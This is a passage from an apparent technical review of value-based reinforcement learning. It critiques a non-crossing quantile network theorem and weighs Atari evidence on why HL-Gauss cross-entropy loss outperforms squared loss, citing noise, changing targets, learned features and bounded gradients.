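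*Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits m quantiles of the return in each round of fitted Q-iteration. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is τ · u when the target exceeds the prediction by u, and (1 − τ) · u when it falls short by u. This limits an outlier's pull on the prediction, however large the outlier is. The network outputs the average of the quantiles, which serves as the Q-value, and the gaps between them, which are always positive and so keep the quantiles in order.

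Their theorem replaces the assumption of bounded rewards with that of a finite moment of order p, for some p > 1. This weaker assumption adds an error of order m^(−(p − 1)/p)/(1 − γ), because m quantiles miss part of the tails. Halving this error takes 4 times as many quantiles for p = 2 and 2,048 times as many for p = 1.1.

Two problems weaken the result. The proof needs an assumption that, in its usual form, requires an interval next to every quantile to contain at least a fixed amount of probability. Only a probability of 1 − τ lies above the quantile at level τ, so that amount must shrink at least as fast as 1/m, and the theorem leaves out this dependence on m. The stated rate, n^(−2β/(4β + r)), is also too fast. For β = 1 and r = 4 it is n^(−1/4), but the example with a bump in each cube rules out any rate faster than n^(−1/6). The regression bound in the same paper also gives n^(−1/6).

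### Noise, changing targets and features

According to the theorems, other losses have an advantage because of noise, and some of the Atari evidence supports this. Farebrother and colleagues normally made the games random by repeating the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. When they removed this randomness, HL-Gauss and squared loss performed about equally. One figure caption states the opposite, but the main results agree with the paper's text. When they added noise to the rewards in stored data, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared loss.

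In another test, they trained agents to evaluate the policy that had collected the data, using the next recorded action in each target instead of the best one. These targets are still noisy, but most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. This suggests that cross-entropy also helps the network follow targets that change as the policy improves, a benefit that no regression theorem with a fixed Q can describe.

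The effect of network size is also hard to explain by noise alone. The theory suggests that the loss should matter less as the function class becomes more flexible, but on Asteroids the advantage of HL-Gauss grew with the network. The theorems don't explain why HL-Gauss does better than two-hot encoding either, since both have nearly the same mean.

Better features may account for part of the difference. When Farebrother and colleagues froze the trained networks' features and learned a new linear output layer, features from HL-Gauss gave the best results. Limiting the outputs to a fixed range does not explain the gain, because a network with the same bins but a squared loss did no better than ordinary regression.

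Easier optimisation may also explain the benefit of cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to the score for bin i is p̂_i − p_i, which always lies between −1 and 1. With squared loss, the derivative grows with the error, so a task with returns in the thousands can overwhelm one with returns near 1. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) reports that cross-entropy balances the gradients across tasks, and that a large regularised network scaled best with this loss. *XQC* (2025) attributes the benefit to bounded gradients and a better-conditioned loss, whose curvature differs less between directions. It combines 101 bins with normalisation of both the activations and the weights, and *XQCfD* (2026) keeps this design for learning from demonstrations. The two kinds of normalisation also stabilise the effective learning rate, so the success of the complete method does not show how much the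 loss contributes.
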